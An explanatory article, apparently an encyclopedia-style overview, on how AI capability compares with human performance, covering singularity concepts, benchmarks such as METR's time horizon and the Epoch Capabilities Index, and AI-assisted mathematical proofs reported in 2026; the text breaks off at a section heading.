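# Will AI systems keep growing more capable than humans at complex tasks? Learning from errors and the prospect of growth without a singularity

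## What do “more capable than humans” and “singularity” mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that normally takes human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or arguing a case. During the 2020s they began to outscore skilled people on a growing number of such tasks, and researchers disagree about how far they can improve. Some expect AI to pass people at one task after another at a roughly steady pace. Others expect what they call a singularity, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and progress then speeds itself up. Writers use both "more capable than humans" and "singularity" in different ways.

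### Models, agents and training

Current AI systems run on a *model*. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine the model's output for a given input. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

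An *agent* is a model that works in steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line. To repair a faulty program, an agent opens the files, changes some lines, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The messages guide its next step but don't change its weights.

Training has two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict existing material. Given the words "water boils at 100 degrees", it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the word that actually followed more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The correct answer at this stage is whatever the original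 text contains, and people wrote most of that text.

The second stage includes *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. The score, called the reward, may reflect which answers people preferred, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A task that allows such a check is called a *verifiable task*. Until about 2025, most gains came from larger models and more pretraining. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from this second stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This shift makes it more important which errors a machine can detect and score.

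### Better than which people?

The lowest bar in common use is the performance of an ordinary adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would outperform at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would outperform almost everyone on each. Even the higher threshold leaves out most specialists, since a representative sample of adults contains very few surgeons or number theorists.

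An experiment on persuasion shows most clearly how much the choice of people matters, because the task stayed the same while the opponents got better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did. Its lead was 5.6 points over laypeople who had come through a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 over elite competitive debaters who had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, it still led by 4.1.

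In the first round, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers then held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. So the AI was more persuasive in a text chat, but no more persuasive per message. The first result matters to a campaign manager choosing between the two, and the second to someone asking whether AI finds better arguments.

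Whether a model outperforms people can depend on how the people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 models the same questions about images. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Neither condition shows the best people can do, because nobody could zoom in on small details. On one set of detailed images with two possible answers per question, people in this study got at best 61% right, while the set's developers had reported a human score of 99% under their own conditions. Such gaps are hard to explain because benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) often come with little information about the people tested. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced image benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score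 and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

The most cited measure for professional work comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the timed experts are software, machine-learning and security specialists with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, but do not know the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who had worked on the same code for years might need much less. METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for timing people could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. For six tasks in the original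 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people had a fixed eight hours and could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with the best available expert at choosing and interpreting experiments in AI research. At least two specialists attempted each of eight problems, without AI help in planning, and the best attempt became the baseline. People and models had equal budgets of 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts' best attempts took 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a comparable result, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much.

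All these comparisons are between AI and individual people. A company or laboratory divides work among specialists who correct one another, so a model that outperforms each specialist may still fall short of the group. But a developer can run many copies of a model at once, so the right comparison for a human team may be a team of agents.

Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because testing the model alone reveals little about how the product will perform. They concede that counting the tools is like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

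The choice of which tasks to test is also biased. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can use those same tasks for reinforcement learning. METR therefore considers it hard to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate real-world performance. A model's abilities are also uneven, or "jagged" as researchers call it, so "more capable than humans" makes sense only for a specified task, group of people and set of conditions.

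### Four shapes of growth

Forecasts of AI usually assume one of four patterns. The table shows each of them starting from a capability of 1, in arbitrary units.

| Growth | Rule | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds the same amount each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | multiplies by the same factor each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
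| Hyperbolic | each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |
| Levelling-off | nearly doubles at first, then slows towards a ceiling of 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

Exponential growth is easy to overlook early on. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) illustrates this with the tale of an emperor who agrees to pay the inventor of chess in rice, with one grain for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square, the total is 18 million trillion.

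Hyperbolic growth differs in kind because it fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. In the table, the first doubling takes three years, the next one and a half, the next nine months, and so on, for a total of six years. Yet its row grows the slowest for the first four years, and the levelling-off row looks exponential at first. A few years of data can therefore fit several patterns that later diverge sharply.

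METR ran into this problem when it fitted curves to its time horizons. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A levelling-off curve couldn't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling, because the data showed no slowdown yet and tiny differences in the data changed the estimate wildly. The exponential fit covers only past models, so it cannot rule out a later ceiling.

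Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on how it is measured. When Jaffe and Sherburn ranked models by how much computing time they saved, the best models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When they used the same experiments to rank the models by the quality of the final result, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months.

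### Where “singularity” comes from

The oldest of the main ideas does not depend on the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is about the strictest human baseline anyone has proposed. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2000.

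The argument has a gap, because improvements can continue forever without adding up to much. For example, the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on always rises but never reaches 2. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to find, and whether AI research works like that is an empirical question. Current writers call the process recursive self-improvement and ask what AI would have to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through software alone from loops that also need better chips or more chip factories.

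The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a 1950s conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of a mind greater than ours, whose actions we could not foresee. It would go too far to say that we could foresee nothing, since a weak chess player who cannot guess a champion's next move can still safely guess that the champion will win.

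In Kurzweil's version, progress accelerates without a sudden break. Each technology improves exponentially until its method reaches its limits, then another method takes over and the overall curve continues. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the 21st century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He described this growth as "double exponential" because the doubling time itself would shrink. But he points out that the growth rate would stay finite at every date, and that progress would look like a rupture only to people who could not keep up.

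These ideas are easy to confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, observed that moderate versions of them support one another but strong versions conflict. If we can predict when inventions will arrive by extending smooth curves of past progress, the future after superhuman AI is at least partly predictable, and if AI speeds up its own development, those curves stop applying.

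In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by strength. The loose sense covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable results. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite, which Chalmers shows is possible on paper. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research, and AI does the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, then six months, then three, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. This end point is physically impossible because energy is finite, but acceleration could still continue for a long time and stop far above the human level.

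From here on, "singularity" means growth in capability that keeps speeding itself up until forecasts from past trends fail. Reaching infinity at a finite date is only the mathematical ideal. The idea of self-accelerating growth comes from Good, and the test of whether forecasts fail comes from Vinge. Kurzweil's curve does not count as a singularity as long as people can use it to make accurate forecasts.

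### Fast growth without a singularity

Progress can be fast without a singularity. A capability that starts at a thousandth of the human level and doubles every year reaches the human level in about ten years. Ten years later, it is a thousand times beyond that level, even though its growth rate has stayed the same throughout.

Suppose the human level in the table is 10. The exponential row reaches it during the fourth year, the levelling-off row early in the fifth, the hyperbolic row in the sixth, and the linear row in the ninth. Only the hyperbolic row ends in a singularity. Other starting values would change the order. A ceiling below the human level could keep AI below people for good. If the human level were 25, for example, the levelling-off row would never reach it, because its limit is 20.

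## On which complex tasks do AI systems already outperform people?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had improved partly by playing against itself, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can score every attempt. A computer can also check a mathematical proof if it is written in a suitable form. In 2026, the strongest evidence of AI outperforming people at complex work came from mathematics, while results in other fields are more mixed.

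### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow. A smooth formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule for where a certain function, now called the zeta function, equals zero. If the rule holds, the formula's error grows no faster than roughly the square root of the given number. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula misses by about 38,000, well under the square root of a trillion, which is one million. Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that mathematicians had failed to prove the rule for more than 160 years, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof.

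On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step, rather than as an ordinary paper. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out as text. Alpöge's short outline of the argument made no sense to experts in the field. One of them told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

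Lean's users checked the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests, and the proof passed them all:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent programs compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
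- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed that the steps are valid. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Comparing the statements matters because a proof checker checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it proves the intended theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in that release did not state the theorem announced in the accompanying paper.

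Alpöge chose the direction of the work, and Claude found much of the argument. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote in an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians have long had a proof of an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which certain functions take the place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, builds a function that equals zero many times over at each point to be counted, which limits how many of those points there can be. It relies on something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. By his account, Alpöge got around this by starting from two ideas in a simplified problem and finding a comparable setting for the real one. Claude then suggested imitating Stepanov's repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn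 one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links.

An expert working with Claude succeeded in proving the Riemann Hypothesis, where every mathematician who had tried since 1859, including the best, had failed. We can't tell from this result whether Claude could have done it alone. Quanta Magazine notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Claude's breadth of knowledge probably helped. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and very few people know all of that well. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI, but Masullo said the 940-page draft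 was far from ready and had a number of problems.

### Proofs with little human guidance

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that reduce the work to a few thousand multiplications. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the still unproved claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

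Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what the two proofs establish. Computer scientists call a method efficient if, for a table with n rows, it takes at most n^k steps, or e^(k log n), for some fixed power k. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent by addition and multiplication takes at least e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is a positive constant. For any k, this exceeds n^k once n is large enough, so no efficient method exists. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still settles the conjecture. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than either proof's minimum, so the number of steps actually needed is still unknown.

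People contributed much less to the proof of VP ≠ VNP than to the Riemann proof. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. The result was probably not luck, since two companies' models reached it within hours of each other, using methods that Aaronson thinks look similar.

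On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether a transformation must leave some part of a space in place. When a globe spins, for example, the line through its poles stays put. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps some line to itself. Mathematicians use this to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. For decades they did not know whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions.

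Claude constructed a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a transformation that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians already had such examples for Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles, so it mattered whether the new proof covered Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and that the proof passes three separate checkers. Again, an internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

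Researchers outside the AI companies have had similar results. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster way to compute the minimum-weight set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson, they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They then verified and simplified the argument.

### How selective is the mathematical record?

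Famous solved problems show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI released the largest batch of results on 6 October. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results. Torres cites a *Quanta* article that puts the number at 377 and adds that most came from a single prompt, so people did little to guide them. But people still had to choose the problems and decide which answers to publish.

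Some earlier successes were weaker than they looked. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 were already in earlier papers. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but a model that does so has not outperformed the person who wrote the proof. OpenAI also withdrew three of its October papers within a day because of a sign error.

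The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that sceptics could once reasonably raise that objection. But over three decades, people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. It was also the second Millennium Prize problem to be solved in three months. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the flow of fluids. Earlier work by people had helped make that problem solvable too. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress on it at the same time, building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

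A fixed test reduces selection bias because it counts failures as well as successes. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

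That score doesn't clearly show how far Astra is ahead of people. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so at least one person can match the model on each problem, but hardly anyone could do so across all the fields in the test. Astra therefore outperforms the typical research mathematician at this kind of problem and covers more fields than any specialist.

Such comparisons will get harder because mathematicians increasingly use AI. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. Williams also questions whether the ability to solve such problems carries over to tasks outside mathematics and programming, such as planning a wedding.

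### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting tests judgment about the real world, and forecasts can be checked against what happens. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP (2026) in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But luck affects who wins any contest with a limited number of questions, and the winner's score is weak evidence of how well the average entrant forecasts.

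Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Developers design the bots, which then make their forecasts automatically. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. So the best bots have caught up with professional forecasters but have not clearly passed them.

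In persuasion, AI has beaten elite debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited, although its lead over them after coaching depended on writing more and faster. The AI's replies in the debates came too quickly for a person to guide them. The same study found the AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence than opinion ratings, because people can move a slider after a pleasant conversation without giving anything up.

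### Paid work

Most paid work has no proof checker or final score, so researchers ask people to judge the results. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass.

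In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed on about 21%. The agents work without guidance, and the evaluators count every failure. A second freelancer as good as the first should pass at least half the time, because ties count as a pass. By that standard even the best model falls short of the typical freelancer overall, although it does acceptable work on two in five projects.

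AI does much better on OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, engineers and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, so AI had already passed the typical experienced professional on tasks of this kind.

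The two tests give different results largely because they include different work. A GDPval task supplies the needed material and requires one finished product, often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Freelance projects more often involve sound, video or three-dimensional models, and one broken file can ruin an otherwise good result. A real job also involves finding out what the client wants and changing plans partway through, and GDPval leaves most of this out. AI that wins most GDPval comparisons can therefore do many of a professional's tasks, but not necessarily the whole job.

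### Software and medicine

The length of software tasks that AI agents can finish has grown quickly. In 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had Claude translate the whole project from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. No programmer could translate nearly 49,000 lines a day by hand, and even a large team would struggle to.

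The project suited AI unusually well because the old program already defined what the new one had to do, so an agent could run both and look for differences. A new product has no such reference. Sumner's project also had no comparison team, and a failed rewrite would have attracted less attention. It shows that AI under expert supervision can far outpace the best programmers at translating a large program, but not that AI makes better decisions about what to build.

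Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, found that AMIE, a Google model trained for medical conversations, diagnosed cases more accurately than a group of 20 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios. In each scenario, the actor had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

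AMIE thus outperformed typical primary care physicians in this setting, without a person guiding its replies. The study did not compare it with the best diagnosticians, and the format probably favoured it, since physicians rarely see new patients by text chat and could not examine them or notice how they looked or moved. But AMIE ran on a model that is now several generations old, so the study probably understates what current models can do in the same kind of conversation.

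## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

Many benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, report scores as percentages, which are a poor guide to growth over several years. Scores barely change while a test is far too hard for the models, and they cannot rise above 100% however much the models improve. Two measures avoid this problem: METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an agent can finish, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

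### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times specialists as they attempt each task. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives a single very slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. For two successes of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

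AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, so a new model makes well over a thousand attempts. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight to keep one type of puzzle from dominating the result.

Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

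p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. METR's software finds the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

Suppose the fit gives β = 0.6 and h = 10 hours. A one-hour task is 3.3 halvings shorter than the horizon, and the formula gives an 88% chance of success. A 40-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance drops to 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below 10 hours, or about 2 hours. The same calculation puts the 99% horizon at about 3 minutes.

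Real models show similar gaps. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, so the horizon doesn't imply even odds on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long list of short tasks doesn't count as a long task either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand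 people could solve them in parallel.

### From seven months to less than four

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time on the new set was 131 days, or 4.3 months.

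METR added much longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time with these tasks is about 3.6 months. Citing The Information, Faisal also reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

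A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold. After a year, an agent that started with a horizon of one working week would reach a little over three weeks at the old pace, or ten weeks at the new one.

The doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't establish a steady acceleration. When METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with the new ones, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or a little over 6 months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. For models released since 2024 alone, the January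 data already gave a doubling time of 89 days, which is shorter than the November figure.

So the time horizon has clearly grown faster since about 2024 than it did before, but these figures do not show that it is still speeding up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought the horizon could reach eight hours by then if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They did expand it, but there was no very large jump in progress.

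### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses the same kind of S-curve, but without using how long tasks take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another for its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the numbers that together best reproduce all the known scores.

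In the simplest case, a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))). On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Models at 180 and 190 would both score over 99%, so distinguishing them would require a harder benchmark.

Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. For example, if a 2023 model was tested only on benchmarks A and B and a 2026 model only on C and D, a 2025 model tested on all four makes it possible to place them on one scale. The original study linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way. Because it used existing scores, it cost little compared with timing people on long tasks.

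On Epoch AI's capability scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have improved by 14 points a year since the first one came out in September 2024, a yearly gain slightly larger than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

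By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, with a 90% uncertainty range of 159.3 to 165.8. No release beat it between then and mid-August. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, after GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch said on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI had extended its trend line before these releases, using data up to 1 September. The projected score for 12 November was 168.0, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. A score of 174 is therefore about five months ahead of the trend but just within that range. Two companies reached that level within days of each other, so an error in scoring one model is a less likely explanation. It would take several more releases above the line to show that the pace has changed again, because records tend to come in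 bursts.

### The acceleration of 2024

A faster pace after September 2024 could be an accident of where the data was split. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this by checking how well different curves predict results that were not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the early AI models only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They tested eight types of curve, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola.

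Three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer before answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the data cannot isolate the cause. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, provides some evidence. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.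 However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration could have gone undetected.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers. So the speed-up has been clearest where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, and progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to score. For example, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR staff found none of the evaluations useful.

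There may have been a second acceleration recently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. An index like the ECI could in principle detect such a change early. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their method reliably detected it within two to three months. A gradual acceleration would be harder to detect, because their test assumed a single sharp break.

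### How accurate are the human times?

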